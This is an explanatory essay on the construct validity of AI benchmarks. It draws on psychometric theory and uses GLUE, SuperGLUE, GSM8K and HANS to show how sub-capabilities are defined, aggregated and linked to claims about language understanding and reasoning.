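# Construct validity of AI benchmarks: how sub-capabilities are defined and linked to the capability being measured

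## What it means for a benchmark to measure an ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies publish AI models' scores and use them to rank models and track progress. People usually want to use the scores to draw conclusions about an ability, such as reasoning or understanding language, rather than about the items themselves. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, meaning a quality that nobody can observe directly and that testers have to infer from results. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its scores support claims about the construct its designers name.

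GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, is a simple example. Each word problem is an item, and solving such problems is the task. Success at the task stands for multi-step mathematical reasoning, which is a sub-capability, meaning a narrower ability that is part of a broader one or that the broader one needs. When people discuss the scores, they treat mathematical reasoning in turn as a sign of reasoning in general, which is the overall capability. The chain from item to overall capability therefore has three links, and each needs different evidence.

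Between item and task the matter is mostly statistical. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical analysis of what benchmark scores can support, list three conditions that together suffice. The items must be independent of the model, so that nobody has trained the model on them. They must be independent draws from one population of possible items. And there must be enough of them. The average error on the $n$ test items then estimates the error to expect on the whole population:

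$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to item $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the scoring rule. GSM8K already has a problem at this step. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, notes that scores dropped significantly when other researchers tested models on new problems of the same kind. The likely reason is contamination, meaning that the published problems, or very similar ones, were in the training data.

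Inferring a sub-capability from performance on a task requires evidence that success depends on that sub-capability and little else. GSM8K's creators attribute the difficulty of its problems to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. A model can therefore fail by misreading the question or by miscalculating. To guard against arithmetic errors, the creators gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues recommend building such a remedy into the benchmark itself, because otherwise scores vary with the harness, meaning the software, prompts and tools through which a model takes the test. They also recommend measuring how much each skill contributes.

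Linking a sub-capability to an overall capability requires an account of what the overall capability consists of and how its parts combine. No amount of test data can supply this account, and without it there is nothing for the data to confirm. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but ask for more clarity when the interpretation extends to logical reasoning. Their assessment seems right, and it fits a common pattern in which claims about broader capabilities have less support.

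When the link between a benchmark and an ability is weak, the scores can sometimes still support a narrower claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 classes and that computer-vision researchers long used to measure progress. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking also held up well on other image collections. ImageNet scores are therefore decent evidence that one model classifies images better than another, but poor evidence of how often either will be wrong on images in general.

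### Kinds of evidence

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s, and two people involved in that work, Cronbach and Meehl, explained its logic in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They start with a simpler case, in which an employer gives applicants a test with blocks and checks whether the scores predict job performance. If they do, he need not care what the test measures, because job performance is his criterion. Construct validation becomes necessary when no available criterion or list of contents fully captures the quality in question. This is nearly always the case for claims about "reasoning" and "understanding".

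In their example, a test's scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. This is convergent validity, meaning that tests of the same construct agree with one another. The scores hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. This is discriminant validity, the requirement that tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same construct do.

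Work on benchmarks often discusses two further kinds of evidence. Content validity concerns whether the items are a fair sample of everything the construct covers. Predictive validity concerns whether scores predict performance not used to compute them, such as how well a model does in practical use. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend observing people as they take the test. If students lose marks on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, the tester would be wrong to treat their low scores as evidence of weak mathematics. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to read its wrong answers carefully.

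Tests go wrong in two main ways, and Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, holds that every test suffers from both to some extent. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ because of something other than the construct. Such factors can make a test too hard, as when a history exam demands more reading skill than history requires, or too easy, as when some candidates already know the passage in a comprehension test. Similarly, a benchmark that requires a particular output format can mark down a language model that knows the answer, and contamination can raise a model's score because the model encountered the test items in training.

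Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test is not always obvious, because it depends on how the construct is defined. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This skill is a source of irrelevant variation in scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had defined to include communication. One therefore has to specify the parts of a construct before separating relevant from irrelevant influences on a score.

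### Three accounts of validity

Theorists agree on much of this but disagree about what validity is. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a stated set of expected relations among constructs and observable results. To explain what anxiety is, for example, a researcher states what should cause it, what should accompany it and what behaviour it should lead to. The researcher then validates an anxiety test by checking those expectations against data. Cronbach and Meehl admit that psychology's networks are sketchy and that a failed prediction does not show whether the test or the theory is at fault. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that their account is nonetheless the best of the three for language models.

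Messick treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use test scores, not of the test itself. On this view, it makes no sense to call GSM8K valid or invalid, because its scores may be good evidence of skill at school mathematics but poor evidence of reasoning. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this idea into a procedure, which is to write out the argument from the score to the claim, with all its assumptions, and then test the assumptions. He compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the whole argument fails if one step does. The joint standards of the main American testing organisations, as quoted by Shepard (2016) in *Evaluating test validity*, similarly define validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses.

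Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think both of these views overlook a simple idea, which is that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, correlations with other tests are irrelevant, and validation research should study how the attribute produces the answers. This standard is hard to meet for AI. To validate a reasoning benchmark, for example, someone would have to identify something in a model that amounts to reasoning and show that it produces the answers.

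The choice between these accounts matters less for everyday practice than one might expect. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard Borsboom's account and Kane's as compatible, since the first concerns what validity is and the second how to establish it. But the accounts differ on how to interpret similar rankings from two benchmarks called "reasoning". If a network predicts this agreement, the agreement counts as support. For Borsboom and colleagues, it leaves open why the rankings agree, which is the question they care about.

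### Parts that reflect an ability and parts that make one up

If scores on the parts of a benchmark barely correlate, whether that is a problem depends on how the parts relate to the whole. They can relate in two quite different ways.

In a reflective construct, one underlying quality shows in all the parts. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of melancholia, whose signs are low mood, tiredness and disturbed sleep. If the melancholia deepens, all the signs should worsen. They should therefore correlate, and a tester could drop one without changing what the scale measures.

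In a composite construct (the technical literature says "formative") the direction is reversed, and the parts jointly make up the whole. The standard example is the APGAR score, which doctors and midwives use to sum up the condition of a newborn baby. They give 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and add up the points. Nobody supposes that a single hidden quantity produces all five. A baby with a strong heartbeat and bluish hands is no embarrassment to the APGAR score, because the score exists to combine things that can come apart. Avila and colleagues write the composite case as

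$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \zeta$$

where $\eta$ is the construct, the $x$'s are the parts, the $\gamma$'s are their weights, and $\zeta$ stands for whatever determines the construct and is missing from the list. The parts may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. But nobody can drop one for free. Take breathing out of the APGAR score and what remains is a measure of something else.

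The type of construct determines which statistical test is fair. Testers often report internal consistency, a measure of how strongly a test's items correlate with one another, as a sign of quality. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, a set of standards for health questionnaires agreed by a panel of experts, treats that figure as meaningful only for reflective constructs, whose items are all effects of the same underlying trait. It gives the counterexample of a stress questionnaire that asks about job loss, divorce and a death in the family. These events need not occur together, so a lack of correlation between them doesn't mean the questionnaire is flawed. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argued in 1955 that correlations among items support validity only if the theory of the trait predicts them, and that high internal consistency can even lower validity.

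A composite must still meet requirements, but they are different ones. *The validity of the diabetes self-management questionnaire (DSMQ) in Hungarian patients* gives two: the parts should cover the phenomenon fully and visibly, and the total should correlate with outside signs of the same phenomenon. Arguably, someone also has to justify the weights. For a benchmark of "general intelligence" made up of a dozen abilities, this means arguing that the list leaves out nothing important and that the total score predicts something outside the benchmark.

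Many benchmarks mix the two structures. A designer may treat overall intelligence as a composite of abilities such as memory and reasoning, while treating each of these as a single ability that several tests reflect. Low correlations among the memory tests would then be a problem, but low correlations between the memory tests and the reasoning tests would not. If the designer has not said which structure applies at which link, critics can object to weak correlations and defenders can dismiss them, and readers cannot tell from the benchmark's description who is right.

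### Factor analysis and item response theory

Two statistical methods do much of the work in testing whether parts belong together. Both assume the reflective structure.

Factor analysis begins with a table that has a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. The analyst looks for a small number of unseen dimensions, or factors, that would explain why the columns rise and fall together. In words, scores = loadings × factors + error. With a single factor, Avila and colleagues write it as

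$$y_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score on test $i$, $\eta$ is the test-taker's standing on the factor, $\lambda_i$ is the loading, meaning how strongly the factor affects that test, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything about the score that the factor leaves unexplained. If the analyst first puts all scores on a common scale, and if the errors are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the correlation between two tests is simply the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. A test with a loading of 0.9 and one with a loading of 0.3 should correlate at only 0.27. The analysis runs this arithmetic backwards, from the correlations in the table to the loadings that would best reproduce them. When one dimension accounts for most of the variation that the tests share, statisticians call it a general factor. When one is not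 enough, the analyst adds a second, and each test gets a loading on both.

Factor analysis produces unnamed factors, and people often go wrong when they interpret them. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator who builds an intelligence test out of seven subtests. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities all load on one large factor, while reaction time and two other simple measures do not. He concludes that intelligence is verbal skill, and further findings support him at first. Then a block puzzle with mimed instructions also loads heavily on that factor, which casts doubt on the verbal interpretation even though the earlier correlations have not changed. For language models, a general factor could just as easily reflect the amount of training as a single ability, because models with more training tend to do better at most tasks.

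Item response theory works with single items in place of whole tests. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the test-taker and $b$ is the difficulty of the item, both on the same scale. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. One unit of ability above the difficulty raises it to about 73%, and two units to about 88%. Difficulty is the one parameter that each item has, and more elaborate versions add others, such as how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The attraction is that abilities and difficulties come apart, so an analyst can compare models that took different items, provided that there is enough overlap to put the items on one scale.

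The one-parameter model makes the strong assumption that all the items measure one ability. Two test-takers who answer the same items and get the same number right receive the same estimate of $\theta$, whichever items those were. An AI model that fails every geometry problem therefore gets the same estimate as one that makes the same number of mistakes spread evenly across topics. That is reasonable if the items really do measure one ability, but fitting the formula does not show that they do. The analyst has to check separately whether some groups of items behave differently from the rest.

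The assumption is wrong for a composite construct. The diabetes paper warns that routine use of factor analysis or item response theory on a composite may lead researchers to discard good items and call the whole index unreliable. For example, a factor analysis of the APGAR score might well lead researchers to drop skin colour.

### What an average hides

Most benchmarks with several parts combine their task or sub-capability scores into a single number, called an aggregate score. GLUE, an early suite of language-understanding tasks, did this. The usual method is a plain average.

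Suppose one model scores 90, 90 and 30 on three sub-capabilities, and another scores 70 on all three. Both average 70, so they would tie on a leaderboard. Yet the second model is the better choice for anyone who needs the third sub-capability, and the first is better for anyone who needs only the other two. Avila and colleagues call this a cancellation effect, in which high and low scores offset each other and the total conceals both.

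Messick discusses the same problem in a test for placing students in either a calculus course or remedial algebra. A total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Whether it should depends on how calculus uses those skills. If calculus needs every skill, the total is the wrong summary, and the school would do better to set a minimum for each. Messick's general principle is that a test should combine its parts in the same way that they combine in the construct.

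The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. If the weakest ability sets the limit, the invented models score 30 and 70. A geometric mean, which penalises unevenness less severely, gives about 62 and 70. With a weighted average that gives the third ability one fifth of the weight and the others two fifths each, the first model leads by 78 to 70. If the third ability instead gets three fifths and the others one fifth each, the first model trails by 54 to 70. All of these are legitimate calculations from the same six numbers. The only basis for preferring one is a view about how the sub-capabilities produce the overall capability, so the choice of rule is a claim about the top link of the chain, even if nobody intended it as one.

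### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed published benchmarks to count how often designers deal with these matters. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 2,189 mentioned benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each article, the reviewers filled in a long questionnaire about the benchmark's target ability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

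The team had two people independently review 46 of the papers to see how much the answers depended on the reviewer. Agreement was scored on a scale where 0 means the reviewers agreed no more than chance and 1 means they always agreed. It averaged 0.524 across 30 questions, which is moderate, but was considerably lower on the questions behind the best-known findings.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between reviewers |
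|---|---|---|
| Designers define the target ability | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | 0.317 |
| The target is a composite of sub-abilities | 61.2% | 0.378 |
| Designers offer any evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |
| Designers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |

The 78.2% in the top row is uncertain, because two experts reading the same paper agreed on whether it defined its target in only 54% of cases. Many definitions may be vague enough for one reader to accept and another to miss. The share of contested definitions is also inexact. The review's text puts it at 47.8%, but the counts in its appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, would put it slightly above half, so the data support only "about half." The low figure for statistical testing should be more reliable, since it is fairly easy to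 tell whether a paper reports error bars, although that is a guess.

Benchmark designers seldom claim more than their definitions allow. In the review's appendix, reviewers judged the claims consistent with the scope of the paper's own definition in 435 papers and inconsistent in 18, and they agreed well on this question (0.854). The weakness is in the definitions and in the evidence that the tasks match them. About 35.2% of the papers compare results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities, the minimum for checking convergent validity. Only 23 papers compare their results with results from a more realistic setting. The review reports a link to such a setting for 31.2% of benchmarks, but most of these qualify because reviewers considered the benchmark itself realistic.

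The review covers academic articles only up to the end of 2024, so it cannot show whether benchmark designers have since improved. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

The review recommends that designers work out whether what they want to measure has sub-components and, if it does, measure each one separately. Reviewers recorded separate measurement in 261 cases and its absence in 46, and the question did not apply to most of the rest. Separate scores would reveal the difference between the two invented models, but not whether the sub-components are the right ones or add up to the ability in the benchmark's title.

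Bean and colleagues qualify the advice by noting that a benchmark combining several measures of the same concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate. This holds most clearly for reflective constructs, where each test is an imperfect sign of one ability and the errors tend to cancel as the number of tests grows. In a composite, a low score on one part may reflect a real weakness, and adding it to the other scores can hide that weakness from users who need to know about it.

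## GLUE and SuperGLUE: general language understanding as a set of tasks

In 2018, most language-processing models did a single job, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. To encourage models that could do many such jobs, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing datasets into a suite, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, with a public leaderboard and one overall score. In little more than a year, models scored too high for the suite to measure much further progress, so much of the same team introduced a harder one in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). Both suites were meant to measure general language understanding, but neither paper explains how its tasks together make up that ability.

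### How the designers chose the tasks

GLUE combines nine existing datasets that researchers already regarded as challenging and interesting. The selection was meant to cover a range of text genres, dataset sizes and levels of difficulty. The GLUE paper explains that it did not simply reuse SentEval, an earlier collection, because many of SentEval's tasks were closely related to sentiment analysis and models had nearly solved several others.

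The SuperGLUE team publicly called for task proposals and received about 30. A task had to test whether a system can understand and reason about English text. It had to be too hard for the systems of the time but solvable by most college-educated English speakers without specialist knowledge. It also needed automatic scoring that agrees with human judgement, existing public training data, a fairly simple format and a suitable licence. The team then tried the remaining tasks on people and on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and dropped those that people found too hard or BERT found too easy. They also kept the two hardest tasks from GLUE.

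| Task | Suite | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GLUE | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | GLUE | Judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | Accuracy |
| MRPC | GLUE | Decide whether two sentences from the news mean the same | Accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | GLUE | Decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | Accuracy and F1 |
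| STS-B | GLUE | Rate the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5 | Two correlations |
| MNLI | GLUE | Decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | Accuracy |
| QNLI | GLUE | Decide whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question | Accuracy |
| RTE | Both | Decide whether one text implies another | Accuracy |
| WNLI, WSC | GLUE, SuperGLUE | Work out what a pronoun refers to | Accuracy |
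| BoolQ | SuperGLUE | Answer a yes/no question from a passage | Accuracy |
| CB | SuperGLUE | Decide whether a text implies a clause embedded in it | Accuracy and F1 |
| COPA | SuperGLUE | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | Accuracy |
| MultiRC | SuperGLUE | Mark each proposed answer to a question about a paragraph true or false | F1 and exact match |
| ReCoRD | SuperGLUE | Fill in a name missing from a statement about a news article | F1 and exact match |
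| WiC | SuperGLUE | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | Accuracy |

(F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The Matthews correlation is 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect answers, and the leaderboard multiplies it by 100.)

Only the first of SuperGLUE's requirements concerns what language understanding is, and it more or less restates the goal. The others concern practicality and room for improvement. That is sensible for a contest, but it means that the choice of tasks depended partly on which ones BERT performed poorly on in 2019.

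### What went into the average

Both suites use a macro-average, in which every task counts the same however many items it has. Where a task has two scores, the designers average those first:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_{m=1}^{M_k} s_{km}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, $M_k$ is the number of scores for task $k$, and $s_{km}$ is the model's $m$-th score on task $k$. WNLI, with 146 test items, therefore has the same weight as QQP, with 391,000.

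The GLUE average combines different kinds of scores. A model that guesses blindly scores about 0 on CoLA, but a model can score 65.1 on WNLI by always giving the more common answer. No early model did better on WNLI, so GLUE's designers entered 65.1 for all of them. This added about seven points to each model's overall score for a task that none of them could do.

The SuperGLUE paper presents the benchmark's average score as a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress in "general-purpose" technology for understanding English. This is a weaker claim than one about how much any model understands. The paper explains that the tasks are weighted equally for lack of "a fair criterion" for weighting them differently. Equal weights do little harm if the tasks all reflect one ability, but if the construct is a composite of the tasks, giving grammar the same weight as Quora questions needs a justification.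 Neither the GLUE paper nor the SuperGLUE paper states which kind of construct its average is meant to represent.

### A list of parts outside the score

GLUE came with something like a list of sub-capabilities, in a separate diagnostic set that did not count towards the score. In each of the set's 1,100 examples, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The designers started from a list of linguistic and reasoning phenomena, looked for real sentences that could illustrate them, and lightly edited each sentence to make a pair. They tagged each pair with the phenomena it involves, drawn from about thirty in four groups: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world.

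One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird." The second sentence implies the first, but not the other way round. The pair is tagged for quantifiers and double negation. Since the two sentences share nearly all their words, counting shared words does not help. The designers also checked for giveaways by training two simple classifiers that were given only the second sentence of each pair. These got 32.7% and 36.4% right, close to chance.

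Six language-processing researchers labelled a sample of 100 examples and averaged 0.80 on a three-way version of the Matthews correlation, while the best model scored 0.28. The model's results by phenomenon ranged from 0.85 on universal quantifiers ("all", "every") to −0.26 on restrictivity, which often depends on exactly what a quantifier applies to. But the designers found that in the quantifier examples, the word "all" was often enough to predict the answer. So even a carefully chosen tag does not guarantee that a model needs the ability it names to answer correctly.

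Models also ranked differently on the diagnostic set than on the headline score. The model with the highest GLUE average, trained on all nine tasks together, averaged 70.0 and scored 0.22 on the diagnostic set. The same architecture trained separately for each task averaged 66.5 but scored 0.28 on the diagnostic set. The designers suspect that the other tasks interfered with MNLI, whose classifier supplies the diagnostic answers. If so, the extra points in the average came from other tasks and were not evidence of better handling of negation or quantifiers.

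Wang and colleagues did not expect the diagnostic results to reflect a model's overall performance or its success in applications, because they had picked the examples by hand and there is no natural population of sentence pairs to sample from. They advise using the set to compare models but not categories. The diagnostic set has the most precisely named contents of any part of GLUE, yet Wang and colleagues make the most modest claim for it. GLUE's claim to be "general" rests on the headline tasks, whose names describe a format or a source. A model that gets a Quora pair wrong may have misread a negation, lacked a fact about the world, or applied a different idea of what counts as the same question, and its QQP score doesn't distinguish these causes.

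### Passing the human baseline

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated how well people do on GLUE. For each task, they gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples, then took the majority answer of five workers on each of up to 500 test items. The human average was 87.1. The best model scored 70.0 when GLUE launched and 83.9 in late May 2019. By early July, another model had reached 88.4.

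Some of the models' advantage had little to do with language. On QQP, the best model outscored the crowdworkers by about 13 F1 points. Nangia and Bowman had found it hard to write instructions that matched the answer key, and they suspect that the key follows conventions one can learn only from many examples. BERT had been trained on 364,000 examples, and when Nangia and Bowman trained it on 1,000, it fell below the human score. In the terms of the previous section, familiarity with Quora's labels is construct-irrelevant variance that favoured the models.

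Models took longer to pass the human average on SuperGLUE than on GLUE. People averaged 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and the designers' best model averaged 71.5. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), Microsoft's model of that name became the first single model to pass the human average at the end of December 2020, with 89.9. VentureBeat reported in *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* that a Google system had also passed it by early January. Microsoft announced its result under a similar headline and described SuperGLUE as one of the most challenging tests of natural language understanding. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) included the caution that a higher average does not mean a higher score on every task.

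The single DeBERTa model scored higher than people on three tasks (BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD) and lower on the other five. Its overall lead came mostly from MultiRC, where it was 9 points ahead. Without that task, people would lead by 93.1 to 91.9.

The human baseline for MultiRC is also doubtful. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how the baselines were produced. Four native speakers did MultiRC for unreported pay, which Declerck and colleagues think might explain their high error rate. Workers on ReCoRD earned $3.60 an hour. The human score on BoolQ comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set that models take. The answer keys also contain mistakes. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key answers "true" to the question of whether it is bad to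 wash your hair with it.

Counting the diagnostic sets changes the outcome too. SuperGLUE kept a two-way version of GLUE's set and added a second one, for gender bias, again outside the average. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) includes both sets and expresses each result as a fraction of the human one, which puts DeBERTa at 0.989 of human level. Vega v2, a later leaderboard leader, scored −0.4 out of 100 on the linguistic diagnostic, where the next four systems scored between 68 and 73 and people scored 76.6. This did not affect its ranking. Guessing scores about zero, and the designers' simple baseline, which ignores word order, also scored −0.4. Since Vega v2 led on the tasks themselves, its diagnostic score is probably an artefact of the submission rather than a sign of real incapacity.

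Those four other systems are evidence in SuperGLUE's favour, though. In 2019 the designers' best model had scored 38 on the same diagnostic. Over the following years, systems improved on both the tasks and the named phenomena, as one would hope if the headline score was related to understanding. This is far from proof, because bigger models and more training would produce the same pattern.

### Shortcuts in the inference data

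Four of GLUE's nine tasks are inference tasks, in which the model decides what follows from a text. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) asked whether models with high scores on MNLI, the largest of these tasks, were drawing inferences. They suspected that the models used a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This shortcut correctly accepts "The actor paid the judge" as following from "The judge was paid by the actor", but it also wrongly accepts it as following from "The actor was paid by the judge".

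HANS is a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. The set also tests two narrower shortcuts, based on unbroken strings of words and on complete phrases. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, did well on MNLI's own test items but output "yes" for almost every pair in HANS. On pairs where "yes" was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for chance. BERT did best, but its accuracy was uneven: 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object.

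The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples in MNLI that fit the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so training seldom penalizes a model for adopting the rule. Other work had found BERT good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT had apparently learned the relevant grammar, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that grammar. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe.

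BERT's HANS scores show that a model could score high on MNLI while ignoring who did what to whom. They don't show that BERT understood nothing. They also don't estimate how often it would go wrong on ordinary text, because HANS consists of artificial sentences written to defeat particular shortcuts. One can attribute the problem to the dataset rather than the task, since a better collection of sentence pairs would have lowered the scores of models that relied on the shortcut, but a GLUE score measures performance on the dataset.

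### Does a task need a theory behind it?

Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, reconstructs the argument that benchmark builders usually leave unspoken. To do task $T$ well, an agent needs a set of capabilities $C_T$. Competent speakers have a larger set, $C_L$, and use it whenever they use language. If

$$C_T \subseteq C_L$$

then a model that does $T$ has acquired part of what speakers have, and the field has moved towards its goal.

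This works only if the task really requires the capabilities, and findings like HANS cast doubt on that. Schlangen adds that a test can be sound for people but not for models. People may well be able to do a task only by understanding the sentences, because they could never pick up the statistical patterns that a model finds in 393,000 examples.

The claim must also be specific enough to be wrong, such as "this task requires working out the grammatical structure of a sentence". "This task requires the ability to do this task" is uninformative because it is always true. Making a specific claim requires vocabulary from theories of language, so Schlangen concludes that a benchmark task gets its value from a capability that a theory can name. He finds that the field has no theory of whether or how language competence divides into capabilities.

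*Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, quotes linguists who proposed inference as a test of understanding in 2003. They considered it a necessary criterion but clearly not a sufficient one. On that view, failing the test counts against a model, but passing it leaves open whether the model understands, although some people cite high scores as evidence that it does.

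Practitioners do not agree on what the individual tasks are. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) asked 46 practitioners, mostly academics, to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field defines eight common language tasks. Inference and sentiment analysis, both included in GLUE, seemed the least clear, with ratings from 2 to 6. The team also read the papers behind popular benchmarks and found that creators of benchmarks for the same task list overlapping but different capabilities. MNLI's creators, for example, thought that inference should cover many genres of text, and faulted an older dataset for drawing on only one. The survey is small and records impressions, but it suggests that naming the capability behind a task is harder than it seems.

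Raji and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite dataset can represent general ability. They object to how a few influential benchmarks, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, have come to stand for it. They accept that benchmarks are useful for some purposes, but want researchers to supplement them with other methods, such as audits and tests of particular behaviours.

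Raji and colleagues are right about GLUE and SuperGLUE, but mainly because nobody has described what language understanding covers in a way that would let a designer sample from it. The limited number of tasks matters less, since every exam is finite. A driving test samples only a few streets, yet it supports a conclusion about driving because examiners know roughly what driving consists of and can choose streets to match. SuperGLUE's eight tasks are a sample of the datasets that already existed, had a usable licence and contained tasks on which systems could still improve. A better account of language understanding would weaken Raji and colleagues' objection.

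Both arguments also lose some force if the score is used to compare methods, which is largely how the designers present it. GLUE includes tasks with little training data to favor methods that transfer knowledge between tasks, and it was good at revealing such methods. A model built on ELMo, an early technique for pretraining on plain text, scored 66.5, while GPT scored 72.8 and BERT 80.2. This was a real discovery about pretraining, and it did not require a theory of language competence. The variety of the tasks made it possible, because a technique that helps only with film reviews would not raise the scores on all nine tasks.

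SuperGLUE provides a rough check on whether the ranking carried over to new tasks. BERT averaged 69.0 on it, against 44.3 for a simple model that ignores word order. The designers had excluded tasks on which BERT already did well, which tilted the comparison against BERT, although the simple model was a weak baseline. The exception was WSC, on which BERT did slightly worse than always giving the most common answer.

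The defence supports less than people later wanted to conclude from the scores. SuperGLUE's rules allow a team to submit eight separate models that share nothing, and the designers' own baseline trains a separate copy of BERT for each task. So "general-purpose" describes the training method, and no single trained model has to be general. The human baseline also fits the defence poorly. Wang and colleagues reasonably included it to show how much room for improvement was left. To say that a model has surpassed people at understanding language requires the stronger claim that the tasks represent that ability, which the designers had never argued.

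### Writing the argument down

In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) propose a procedure that would have revealed this at the start. The procedure, Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, adapts a framework from educational testing. Designers first state who will use the benchmark and for what. In each of five modules, they then describe their decisions, justify them, and support the justifications with evidence. Liu and colleagues filled in the procedure's 20-question worksheet for three benchmarks, including SuperGLUE.

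| Module | What designers have to settle | What Liu and colleagues found for SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the benchmark measures and how the parts relate to the whole | Intermediate abilities appear without definitions or a stated connection to language understanding |
| Content | Why these items reveal the ability | Little justification for reusing existing data |
| Adaptation | How models prepare for the test | No prescribed method, so scores may not be comparable |
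| Assembly | Why this selection of items is enough | Existing divisions of the data, with no reasons given |
| Evidence | How answers become scores, and scores a total | Metrics and averaging that follow earlier work |

Liu and colleagues' example for the first row is COPA, which SuperGLUE's designers introduce as a causal reasoning task as though its relevance to language understanding were self-evident. Liu and colleagues draw the connection as a dotted line with a question mark. HELM, a later suite from another team, does better because its designers state the link, which opens it to criticism. They say that seven qualities, such as accuracy and calibration, together reflect a system's practical usefulness. But they too gathered little evidence for their choices, so the link still needs to be tested.

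Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis has limits. They relied on their own reading of the papers that introduced the benchmarks. They also covered only three benchmarks, far fewer than the 445 in the review by Bean and colleagues. Nobody has yet shown that designers who use the worksheet produce better benchmarks, or that they would not treat it as a formality.

Still, WiC, the task about word senses, shows what the questions could have revealed. Under "capability", the designers would have had to define knowing a word's sense and explain why it makes up an eighth of language understanding. Under "content", they would have had to justify testing it with pairs of example sentences, mostly from dictionaries and similar resources. The support question would have led them to the human results, in which people who were not lexicographers and saw no definitions agreed with the answer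 key only 80% of the time. A model that scored 90% would match the dictionary's distinctions more closely than these speakers did, and the designers would have had to say whether that counts as understanding English better.

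## Causal reasoning: one sub-capability traced through its tests

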